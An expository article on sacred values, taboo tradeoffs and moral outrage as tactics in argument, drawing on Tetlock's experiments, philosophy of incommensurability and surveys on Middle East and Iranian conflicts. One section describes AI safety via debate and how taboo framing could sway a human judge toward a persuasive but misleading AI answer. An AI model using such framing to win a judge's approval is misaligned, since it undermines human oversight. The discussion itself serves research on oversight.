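# Sacred values, taboo tradeoffs and moral outrage as tactics in adversarial argument

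## What sacred values, taboo tradeoffs and moral outrage are, and how a debate is judged

Taboo framing means presenting a position as indecent even to consider, instead of arguing that it is wrong. It occurs wherever two sides argue in front of someone who must choose between them, such as a jury, a legislature, the judge of a school debate, or a person comparing the answers of two AI systems. For example, a lawyer might tell a jury that no decent company would estimate what a safety part would save, rather than point out an arithmetical error in a car maker's estimate. That objection applies whether or not the arithmetic is correct.

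Much of the psychology behind the tactic comes from the American psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-workers. They wanted to know why people who routinely compare prices refuse, often angrily, to compare certain things.

### Sacred values and three kinds of tradeoff

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Other psychologists call this a "protected value". Sacred values are often religious but can be secular. The paper's examples include fundamentalists' faith in God, social democrats' commitment to racial equality and radical libertarians' commitment to individual autonomy. A value can be sacred even if people's choices imply that they value it less than they declare. For example, parents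 who call their child's safety priceless still accept the risk of driving the child to the beach.

A routine tradeoff exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house. A taboo tradeoff exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good. Trading a child's life for money is the extreme case. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) gives a domestic example in which your mother serves you Thanksgiving dinner and you ask her for the check. She would take it as a tasteless joke and be hurt if you insisted, though the same request is polite in a restaurant. A tragic tradeoff is a forced choice between two sacred values, as when a hospital has one liver for two dying boys, or when a soldier can visit his dying mother only by deserting his post.

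Alan Fiske, an anthropologist and psychologist, argues that people run their relationships on four basic models. In communal sharing, members of a group take from a common stock without keeping count. In authority ranking, some people take precedence over others. Equality matching covers turn-taking, one person one vote, and the obligation to return a dinner invitation. Market pricing covers whatever people weigh by ratios and prices. On this account, a tradeoff becomes taboo when someone applies one model, most offensively market pricing, to something the culture has placed under another.

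Cultures differ on which tradeoffs are taboo. Fiske and Tetlock report that the Moose people of what is now Burkina Faso were so struck by the French colonizers' use of prices that they told a story in which French parents kept accounts on their children and handed them an itemized bill when they grew up. People within a country differ too. American liberals may object that a market in medical and legal services puts a dollar value on life and justice, where conservatives see an ordinary purchase. So two people can sincerely disagree about whether a tradeoff is taboo, and debaters often try to settle that question in their own favour before anyone discusses the merits.

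### Why the comparison itself can be the offence

Some comparisons are hard to make, but nobody feels insulted by them. Philosophers call two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they can't be exactly equal, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

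A value is constitutively incommensurable with another when weighing it against the other undermines it. Refusing to make the comparison is therefore part of what it means to hold the value. Fiske and Tetlock summarize this as "to compare is to destroy." On this view, someone who puts a price on a friendship stops being a friend.

*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) reconstructs Raz's argument that friendship and money are not comparable in value, a view Chang rejects. In the argument, a billionaire offers you a million dollars to end your friendship with Eve. A real friend refuses indignantly. The refusal expresses high regard for the friendship, so it must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. The belief can't be that the friendship is worth less than the money, or the same. It can't be that the friendship is worth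 more, either, because then you ought to be happy to pay cash for a friendship, as you would for anything worth more than its price, and friends are not willing to do that. The only belief left is that the two are not comparable. Since the refusal is part of being a friend, so is the belief behind it. On this view, someone who thinks money matters more than friends has made no error about their relative worth, but he can't have friends.

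Raz accepts that the same loyal friend may move to a distant city for a better salary, even though this also gives up companionship for money. He thinks the difference is symbolic, because someone who takes cash to stop seeing Eve conveys something about her that someone who takes the job does not.

Chang objects that you can be someone's friend without believing that friendship and money can't be compared. If the billionaire offered one dollar for Eve, surely a friend could judge that she is worth more than that. And if you had never considered whether friendship and money can be compared until a philosopher asked you, your answer could hardly show that none of your past relationships were friendships. Being willing to sell Eve for a dollar would disqualify you as her friend, whatever you believed about comparability.

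This looks right, and it separates weighing a sacred value from being ready to sell it, which taboo framing treats as the same. If Chang is correct, a debater who calls a comparison unthinkable must still give the judge a reason. But her argument is about what friendship requires, and people react before considering it. They hear the question as an insult, and whoever asks it may lose standing before giving a reason.

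Public policy depends heavily on the gap between a direct sale and an indirect one. Most people, Chang notes, would not accept a lump sum to expose themselves to a known carcinogen, yet many accept a higher wage for a job that does exactly that. Economists turn choices of this sort into a number called the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose that 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they pay $10 million, and on average the payment prevents one death among them. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million:

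$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The $10 million figure adds up many small purchases of safety, each as routine as buying a bicycle helmet. It does not mean that any of the 100,000 people would agree to die for that amount. An opponent who says the government thinks your life is worth $10 million makes these purchases sound like a taboo tradeoff between a life and money.

Economists use the word "repugnance" for third parties' objection to a transaction that the people involved want to make. The sale of a kidney by a willing seller to a willing patient is a common example.

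### Moral outrage, and what it does to a judge

Tetlock and colleagues use "moral outrage" to mean a reaction that involves thought, feeling and action. Observers are quicker to conclude that the offender is cruel, irrational or crazy. They feel anger and contempt, and sometimes disgust, and they want to shun and punish the offender.

Tetlock and colleagues' definition extends the punishment beyond the offender to people who merely tolerate the forbidden thought in others or fail to punish it. This may be the most important part of the definition for adversarial argument, because it applies to the judge. A juror who finds for the company, or a debate judge who votes for the team with the shocking proposal, has to explain the vote to people who may now be angry at them. The same researchers predict that merely considering a taboo tradeoff makes people feel tainted, and that they respond with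 moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm their loyalty to the value, such as volunteering for a cause that defends it. Judges have to consider both sides, so they have reason to want to finish quickly.

Moralization is the gradual process by which people come to see a practical question as one of right and wrong. For example, a dispute about how to fund a service becomes a dispute about the character of anyone who would cut it. People may then see an offer to compromise as a bribe.

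### Debate as a way of supervising AI

The same problem has come up in AI training. Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge the systems' answers, and this fails when an answer is too complicated for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed getting round this by having two AI systems argue in front of the person.

Both debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. One suggested rule is that the winner is whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each system learns through training to do whatever makes the judge choose it. After training, the system can answer the question directly, without a debate.

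In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater concludes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not a full list of the merits of Bali and Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice who can't evaluate a champion's moves can still count the score at the end.

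The hope has some mathematical support. In the mathematical version, a fast but limited computer program that can only say yes or no replaces the human judge. By checking a single proposed answer, the program can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once someone supplies them. When two perfect players, Alice and Bob, argue before it, the answer to the question is yes if Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until a last exchange that the program accepts. With enough turns (a number that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question), this procedure settles every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. It shows that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle, provided that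 the judge reads the last step correctly.

Debate with human judges depends on the paper's central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper acknowledges that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it doesn't, training rewards whatever persuades the judges.

Debates about values are harder to judge than debates about facts. *AI safety via debate* draws its examples mostly from factual questions, such as those about a pixel, a passport rule or a prime number. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a later theoretical paper, compares a debate about the solution of a system of equations with one about which of two immigration policies does more social good. The algebra answer is easy to check, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but in the immigration debate a misleading argument may let a compelling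 lie win. Researchers who test debate tend to choose checkable topics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known culprits, which let them count how often judges were wrong. Nobody can do that for the question of whether people should be free to sell a kidney, because even if it has a right answer, as many philosophers think, there is no answer key to check the judges against.

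Taboo framing makes matters worse because refuting it can count against the debater. In the vacation example, Bob can refute a false claim about passports by stating a fact about passports. But if Alice says that no decent person would weigh two things against each other, Bob has to weigh them in front of the judge to show that she is wrong, which is what she has just condemned. Even if he is right on the merits, each sentence of his rebuttal can leave him worse off.

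### Four moves

In practice the tactic takes a few forms, and they can work in either direction, toward outrage or away from it.

- Calling a routine tradeoff taboo. The speaker takes an exchange that people make every day and describes it as the sale of something sacred. The remark about a life being worth $10 million is of this type.
- Recasting a taboo tradeoff as tragic or routine. Here the speaker wants the judge to accept the exchange. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo tradeoff often go along with it after such a redescription. There are two ways to do it, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. One is to talk vaguely of "costs and benefits" and "analysis", which makes the exchange sound routine. The other is to put a second sacred value on the scale: people are more willing to sell an organ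 for transplant when they hear that it is the only way to save lives.
- Moralizing the opponent. The speaker turns from the position to the person who holds it. Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, observe that in communities built around a shared cause, anyone who asks what is so special about the sacred value shows himself to be dim or ill-intentioned. They find the pattern among pro-life activists, libertarians and scientists alike.
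- Refusing the question. The speaker declines to compare at all, on the ground that asking is already wrong. Competitive school and college debate has a formal version, the kritik (from the German for "critique"), an argument that attacks the assumptions, language or ethics of the other side's case.

A judge who recognizes one of these moves still doesn't know who is right, because some questions deserve refusal. Tetlock and colleagues write that a blanket refusal even to contemplate certain thoughts can be commendable, since it shows which community and values a person stands by. Their list of taboo tradeoffs includes buying votes and paying someone else to serve your prison sentence, and a politician who carefully costed either one would deserve some contempt.

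A society can also be wrong to lack a taboo. Fiske and Tetlock note that in nineteenth-century West Africa it was respectable to discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a slave, and slaveholders in the American South priced slaves in dollars. Abolitionists were right to use taboo framing, treating such prices as an abomination and the men who quoted them as worse than mistaken.

But *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, by the cognitive scientist Sloman, begins with a contrary case. Paul Jennings Hill, who held as a sacred value that abortion is murder, killed the physician John Britton and Britton's bodyguard. Sloman grants that a sacred value may be the sign of a conscience. But Hill was as sure as any abolitionist that some things are not open to discussion, and an observer who knew only how certain and how angry they were could not have told them apart.

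## The hospital administrator experiments: what makes a tradeoff taboo

Psychologists can measure this kind of anger, at least as people report it. In the 1990s, Tetlock and colleagues ran five experiments to find out which comparisons make people angry, and what people then think of whoever made the comparison. Participants read short cases and rated their reactions. In the best-known case, a hospital administrator must decide whether to spend a million dollars on one sick boy.

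### What activists would let people buy

In the earliest experiment, between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups that ranged from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party. They classified students by ideology only if, besides belonging to a group, the students answered questions about regulation, incomes and personal freedom in line with that ideology. Only 90 did: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians.

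The students imagined that they could permit or ban 14 kinds of transaction. Five were routine, such as buying food or a house, or paying a lawyer. The other nine exchanged money for something the researchers expected most Americans to hold sacred, such as votes, organs, citizenship, adoption rights for orphans, or a substitute to serve out a prison sentence. On 7-point scales the students rated how angry and upset each transaction made them, and how cruel, irrational or crazy someone would have to be to allow it. They also said whether they would want to end a conversation in which someone asked for their views on the transaction. The researchers combined these answers into an outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for the nine taboo tradeoffs and 2.68 for the routine ones.

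Liberals and conservatives largely agreed, though liberals objected more to the sale of medical and legal services. Socialists objected to the taboo tradeoffs and also to many ordinary purchases. Libertarians barely reacted to either, but their written comments expressed outrage at "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties to justify new regulations. These differences support the idea that whether a tradeoff is taboo depends on the community, although the evidence on libertarians comes from only twelve students.

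The questionnaire also asked about people who tolerate an offence. Students rated a member of the student government who refused to oppose funding for a campus group after it had invited a speaker who wanted to let people buy adoption rights. Students who scored higher on anger and on harsh judgments of character also tended to rate this official more harshly, but the ratings were only loosely related (the correlations were 0.29 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Of everyone students rated in the five experiments, this official comes closest to a judge who declines to condemn, and the result suggests that the anger spreads to such people in a much weaker form.

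Each student also had a chance to volunteer for a campaign against a fictitious ballot proposition that would legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half were asked before they saw the list of transactions and half afterwards. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had seen the list first (5.68 and 5.46 on a 7-point scale, against 4.35 and 4.48). Socialists were willing to help and libertarians were not, regardless of the order.

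Tetlock and colleagues interpret the difference as the moral cleansing they had predicted. They also acknowledge that the list may simply have convinced students that people who want to sell babies are a real political force. That would be a sensible reason to volunteer against them, and the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from cleansing.

### One boy and a million dollars

In the second experiment, each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, the director of health care management at a major hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, but the operation will cost the hospital $1,000,000 that it could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old.

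The stories also differed in how Robert decided and what he chose. Some readers learned that he saw the decision as easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and needed "much time, thought, and contemplation". With two kinds of tradeoff, two ways of deciding and two outcomes, there were eight versions, each with about 28 readers.

Readers rated the decision on qualities such as fairness, wisdom and morality, and said how much it disgusted them. Outrage averaged 5.41 on a scale from 1 to 7 when Robert kept the million dollars for the hospital, and 2.45 when he spent it on Johnny. In the tragic version, outrage was nearly the same whether he saved Johnny (3.72) or the other boy (3.81).

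How long Robert deliberated strongly affected how people judged him. Taking a long time to decide made him look worse when he was weighing a boy's life against money, but better when he was choosing which of two boys to save.

| Average outrage at Robert (1 to 7) | Decided quickly and easily | Decided slowly and with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boy or money, both outcomes together | 3.23 | 4.48 |
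| Boy or money, and he saved the boy | 1.51 | about 3.4 |
| Boy or money, and he kept the money | about 5.1 | 5.71 |
| One boy or the other, both outcomes together | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation added nearly two points to readers' outrage when Robert saved the boy, as they wanted. It added only about 0.6 of a point when he kept the money, since they were already close to as angry as they would get. Tetlock and colleagues suppose that readers distrusted the character of a man who needed so long to weigh a boy's life against money. Saving the boy didn't fully clear him, perhaps because the decision seemed close enough that he might choose the money next time.

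This makes careful decisions harder to defend. Serious institutions tend to study hard questions for a long time and to write down what they considered. If an opponent gets the audience to see the question as a choice between a life and money, the opponent can also attack the institution for how long it deliberated, even if it chose the life.

Readers were more willing to condemn Robert than to punish him. Their combined score for whether he should lose his job and whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision averaged 3.01 in the taboo version and 2.67 in the tragic one. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, and the difference between them was at the edge of statistical significance. Readers most wanted to punish Robert when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

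Moral cleansing appeared here too. Readers of the taboo version were more willing than readers of the tragic version to help a city campaign to increase organ donation (4.88 against 4.06). They were especially willing when Robert had agonized over the money, and about equally so whether or not he saved Johnny. Here as well there is a practical explanation, because a story about a dying child may make the need for medical resources feel urgent. But the tragic version gives a more direct reason to donate organs, since a boy loses his chance of a liver because there is only one, and its readers were less willing to help, which somewhat favours the cleansing account.

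The wording about Robert's deliberation changed both how long he took and how hard he found the choice, which limits what one can conclude. Readers may have minded only that a million dollars tempted him, and not the time he took. An administrator who spent three months checking the figures without feeling torn might have kept his reputation, but no version of the story described one.

The other feature is the money itself. Spending $1,000,000 on equipment and good doctors would presumably save other patients, but the taboo version doesn't mention them. If it had said that the new equipment would keep several other children alive, the same budget decision would have been a tragic tradeoff, and readers would probably have admired Robert for taking his time. Their anger therefore depended partly on which facts the story mentioned, as well as on the hospital's situation. An advocate who wanted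 Robert dismissed would also leave out the children the equipment would save.

### Forbidden statistics and a different life of Jesus

People can react this way even when no money is involved. In the remaining three experiments, Tetlock and colleagues studied statistics that people think nobody should use and speculation that believers think nobody should engage in.

In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. In three of the towns, fire or break-ins damaged 10 percent of houses each year, and in the other three, under 1 percent. Some students read that the risky towns were 85 percent Black, some read that they were 85 percent White, and the rest read nothing about race. Liberals who read that the risky towns were mostly Black agreed most strongly that the company should charge the same price everywhere (6.60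 on a 9-point scale, with the next highest group at 4.94). Conservatives gave much the same answers whether the risky towns were mostly Black or mostly White.

The liberals did not dispute the risk figures, or claim that equal prices would earn the company more in the long run, any more than the other students did. They objected that the company should not use the figures even if they were true. Taboo framing relies on this form of objection, since no evidence about fires or burglaries can answer it. But there is also a good reason for the objection here, because higher premiums would fall on people whom discrimination had already made poorer. So someone can refuse to argue about the facts without using a trick.

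Another 330 participants played the insurance agent themselves. They set a premium for a homeowner in a high-risk zone, knowing that the company needed about $1,000 to make a fair profit there, or $430 if it charged the same in every zone. Some participants then learned that 70 percent of the high-risk zone's residents were Black, and they could change the premium they had set. In this group, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had used the risk figures also expressed more interest in attending a rally for racial equality and African American cultural events.

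This was the largest cleansing effect in the paper. It accounted for 21 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 7 or 8 percent in the studies of Robert and of the campus activists, probably because the participants now believed that they had done something wrong themselves. The same liberals were also more willing to help search for a missing student, which has nothing to do with race or insurance. This fits poorly with the theory of Tetlock and colleagues, who expected people to repair the particular value that had come under attack. The researchers concede that it fits better with the psychologist Claude Steele's rival self-affirmation theory, in which any good deed can restore a person's opinion of himself.

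In the last experiment, 225 undergraduates judged claims about how the life of Jesus might have gone. One claim was that if Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary, Jesus would have grown up without a father and become a very different person. A comparison group judged the same reasoning applied to ordinary people, such as the claim that an adult whose father left early would have had a different personality if the father had stayed. Christian fundamentalists were far angrier about the biblical claims (5.40 against 3.31), although they had no special objection to the reasoning when it concerned anyone else. They also planned to do more for religious causes in the coming year. Secular liberals and devout Christians reacted similarly to quite different offences, so it is hard to treat the reaction as a failing of one political side.

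### Changing the description

The tradeoffs a society considers taboo can change. Tetlock and colleagues mention that capitalists eventually bought the sacred land of feudal lords who had run out of money. Tradeoffs can also become taboo. During the Civil War, Americans could respectably pay someone to do their military service, but by the First World War they could not.

Words can produce a smaller shift of this kind within a few minutes. Tetlock's 2003 article reports that recasting a taboo tradeoff often works and tries to explain why. In the passages reproduced in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*, he writes that resources are limited, so a society has to put at least an implicit price on medical care, legal representation and endangered species. Yet its members insist that life, justice and nature have no price. This conflict gives people a motive to accept a description of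 the tradeoff in which nothing sacred is for sale.

Recasting a tradeoff often works, according to Tetlock, but it can leave most people's views unchanged. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a survey in which 60 percent still opposed markets in organs and babies even on the assumption that the poor would have vouchers for them and that every other method had failed.

*From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) reports tests of a third kind of redescription, in which an organization presents a commercial practice as care for a community. The researchers chose churches and drug companies because people expect both to put need ahead of profit, and get angry when either doesn't. For example, when Abbott Laboratories raised the price of one drug by 400 percent to steer patients toward a newer HIV drug, doctors called for a boycott.

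In their opening study, 32 undergraduates rated how ethically acceptable nine ways of attracting members would be for either a church or a credit union. Hiring consultants to rebrand the organization scored 5.53 for the credit union and 3.47 for the church. Free child care during visits scored about the same for both (5.67 and 5.82). In a follow-up, 53 undergraduates read that a church was considering one of these two plans. The rebranding bothered them more (4.21 against 2.21 on a 7-point scale) and made them less willing to join. Both plans are ways to recruit, but only the rebranding looks like a business treating worshippers as customers.

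The groups were small, and the students had probably never thought about church marketing before. McGraw and colleagues report that communal justifications work best when people are not watching the organization's motives closely. When people are alert to an attempt to persuade them, communal justifications become less effective and plain commercial ones become more effective. Judges in trials and debates always know that both sides are trying to persuade them. If the result carries over, an advocate who has to defend a price would do better to call it a price than to talk about family and community. This is a guess, because the consumers in these studies did not hear an opponent describe the practice in harsher terms.

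### Why a taboo makes the choice easier

The readers of Robert's story were judging someone else. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, gave students at the University of Zurich the role of the decision maker to learn what such choices feel like to the person making them. In the taboo case, the student was the head of a village recovering from a flood and could spend the money on either flood protection or improving the look of the village square. This was taboo because safety was at stake on only one side. In a tragic case, a company could either make its factories safer for workers or reduce their pollution. The routine case was a choice between two job offers.

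Choices involving a sacred value can be easy. In the first experiment, 84 students rated the difficulty of choices from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The taboo choices were the easiest, at 2.34, compared with 2.89 for the routine choice and 5.25 for the tragic choices. The taboo choices upset the students slightly more than the choice of a job did. In a second experiment, with 130 students, the order of difficulty was the same (3.11 for taboo, 3.77 for routine and 4.64 for tragic choices), but the extra distress over taboo choices was too small to distinguish from chance. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, likewise found that people reported negative feelings about questions involving taboo values but thought them easy to judge and not worth much thought.

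Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut. A person who treats safety as sacred doesn't need to estimate how much a nicer square is worth, because they can choose on safety alone. When both options involve sacred values, the shortcut leads to contradictory answers, and the person has to think.

Their data don't exclude a simpler explanation, which is that a choice between something important and something trivial is easy whether or not anyone regards the important thing as sacred. Almost everyone preferred the flood defences. In the first experiment, the average answer was 1.26 on a scale from 1 (clearly in favour of the defences) to 7 (clearly in favour of the square), whereas the job offers divided people more. The students' commitment to safety was also fairly mild, averaging 4.85 out of 7 on a questionnaire about how far they treated it as beyond compromise.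 A better test would pair the sacred value with an ordinary good that people badly want, as the story about Robert does with its million dollars, and then check whether the choice still feels easy.

If the shortcut is real, a debater has a strong reason to persuade the judge that only one side of the case involves a sacred value. The judge will then find the decision easy, and may take that ease as a sign that the arguments were one-sided. The opponent's natural reply is to point out what is sacred on the other side, which makes the judge's job less pleasant but gives the judge a reason to keep listening. The judge will also think better of a debater who deliberates, since readers respected Robert for hesitating when he had to choose between two children.

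### How absolute the absolutes are

People who call a value absolute may not have considered any hard cases. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, compare this with agreeing that all apples are red, which seems right until someone mentions a green one. They tested whether asking people for exceptions would have the same effect on protected values, their term for sacred ones.

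In interviews, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest, building a water system with lead pipes, and sterilizing retarded women (the paper's phrase). On average, the students ruled out 57 percent of the actions no matter how great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make the forbidden actions acceptable, and they could do so for roughly half of those actions. For the forest, the figure was 69 percent. Yet the students withdrew only about 10 percent of their answers that no benefit could justify an action.

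A later online experiment with 63 participants had better controls. It used eight cases, among them child labour, the extinction of fish species and dolphins killed by tuna boats. In the relevant comparison, half the participants had to look for exceptions in the first four cases and the other half in the last four. The share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent in the cases where people had searched for exceptions, and barely changed (46 to 47 percent) in the cases where they hadn't. People therefore looked for exceptions only where they were asked to, and finding an exception to one absolute didn't make them doubt the rest.

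Some of the change may have occurred because asking people for exceptions suggests that the researcher hopes to hear them. That can't explain why about half of the people who came up with an exception to an absolute rule in this experiment kept the absolute rule anyway. Keeping it is hard to defend as logic, but it is more reasonable than it looks as a way of living. Someone who says that she would never do a thing may be describing the kind of person she intends to be, without claiming to have checked every possible case.

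Baron and Leshner also asked people to imagine being President of the United States and having to cut one of two government programs that they had declared untouchable. In two-thirds of these conflicts, people saw nothing immoral in sacrificing either program. But they said that "choices like this can always be avoided" in 23 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for unprotected values. People may therefore hold absolute values partly because they believe they will never face a hard choice. They also became less absolute when the violation was small or unlikely, although they had said that amounts made no difference.

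None of this proves that people lie about their sacred values. Baron and Leshner grant that negotiators often make false claims about them as a ploy, but they think that most of the claims in surveys are sincere. They also reject the argument that people who break a rule can't really hold it. A person who learns that she has violated one of her values may regret what she did and keep the value. This is a good reply to the economist who cites the drive to the beach as proof that parents will trade away some of their child's safety, since the parents might say that they ought to have been more careful.

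Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that their participants exaggerated their anger in order to look good. They regard the anger as an internal reaction as well as a public one, but predict that people will express more of it when they must answer to others who share their beliefs. They had not yet tested this prediction, which matters for arguments made to jurors, who have to face one another, and to legislators, who have to face voters. The participants also only said they intended to volunteer, and nobody counted how many turned up.

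The largest doubt about these studies is that most had nothing at stake. Participants lost no money by condemning Robert on a questionnaire, and the hospital in the story didn't have to close a ward to pay for Johnny's liver transplant. In *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) point out that psychologists have documented deference to sacred values largely in low-stakes settings. They argue that deference must decline as the stakes rise, because people can't spend without limit on every sacred cause. Governments and hospitals then have to settle on implicit prices, whatever they say in public, and their opponents can start a fight over who is to blame for those prices.

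## Peace deals and moralized politics: how disputes become impossible to compromise

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied sacred values among people with far more at stake than readers of a story about a hospital. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. About half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Many of the settlers would have to leave their homes if a Palestinian state were created. The refugees claim a right to return to their former lands inside Israel, and this claim is a major obstacle to a two-state peace deal.

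### Adding money to a peace deal

Everyone in the surveys opposed compromise on these issues, but Ginges and colleagues counted as "moral absolutists" only those who rejected any trade, no matter how much their people would gain. By this test, 46 percent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54 percent of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, and roughly 80 percent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

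Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only a painful concession in exchange for peace. Another added something of practical value, usually money. The third left out the money, and the other side instead gave up something it held sacred.

| Who read the deal | Their side's concession | Added money | Added symbolic concession |
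|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
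| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants reported their anger and disgust at the deal, and the researchers measured support for violent opposition to it. As an economist would expect, settlers and students who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it included money. Absolutist settlers, students and refugees became angrier when money was included, and their support for violence rose.

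The absolutists also became angrier when a deal offered to the settlers added the benefit of a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism. Small sums may therefore not fully explain the anger at the offers of money, although a thousand dollars a year is little for Jerusalem, and a low offer can insult someone who would accept a higher one.

The symbolic concessions reduced anger and support for violence. Among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger and disgust were about half as high when Israel made a symbolic concession. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response were about a quarter as high with a symbolic concession as without one. Among refugees, the odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack were about half as high.

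Ginges and colleagues designed these concessions to be made without changing the practical terms. For example, the settlers' deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation of the right of return would not have changed who could live where. Participants seemed to respond to the gesture itself. A formal renunciation could have practical value by making later claims less likely, but the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work or bring peace.

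Leaders on both sides made negotiation conditional on an acknowledgment from the other. In June 2006, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that Hamas could accept a state within roughly the 1967 borders, and that it could negotiate over the right of return once Israel had apologized for 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognized a Jewish state. Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders in the conflict, and in *Reframing Sacred Values* they argue that reframing such values can get past deadlocks of this kind.

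The experiment could randomly assign the deals but not people's sacred values. Absolutists may also have been more religious or less trusting of the other side, and either difference could explain why money angered them. The peace deals were also hypothetical. Even so, the results count against the claim that sacred values give way when the stakes are high, because these people would have had to live with the outcome of a real deal.

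### Iran's nuclear programme

Several of the same researchers helped study whether Iranians had come to treat their nuclear programme, a much newer cause than Jerusalem, as sacred. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports an online survey of 75 Iranians. Half considered a deal in which Iran gave up the programme and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. The other half considered the same deal with $40 billion from the European Union added. People who held the programme sacred predicted that Iranians would support the deal with the added money less and be angrier about it. But only eight people held it sacred, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

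*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), a much larger follow-up, recruited 1,997 Iranians online, more than half of them living in Iran. They read about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Some read only that, some read that the United Nations would also pay Iran $40 billion, and some read that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. The study told 1,418 participants that Iran's programme was producing nuclear energy and the other 579 that it was producing weapons.

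Fourteen percent of the energy group held the programme sacred. Among them, adding either money or the threat of sanctions lowered approval of the deal and led them to predict more anger. Other people's answers hardly changed, so the $40 billion did not increase support in either group. The results were the same after accounting for whether participants thought the deal was misleading, so suspicion of a generous offer does not seem to explain the backlash.

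Neither money nor threats backfired in the weapons group, although 13 percent of that group called the weapons programme sacred. Dehghani and colleagues connect this to the Iranian government's rhetoric, which presented nuclear energy as a national right, while many religious leaders declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. This is plausible, but only 75 people in the weapons group held the programme sacred, compared with 193 in the energy group. A backlash of the same size would therefore have been harder to detect in the weapons group, and the direct test for a difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

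The Iranian case shows how politicians can present a recent policy as sacred. The government compared the nuclear dispute to the struggle to nationalize Iran's oil half a century earlier, and its economics minister compared the sanctions to those that non-Muslim Arabs had imposed on the Prophet Muhammad and his followers. In the survey, people who held the nuclear programme sacred were more religious on average and felt closer to the regime. The survey can't show whether the rhetoric persuaded them or whether they already agreed with it.

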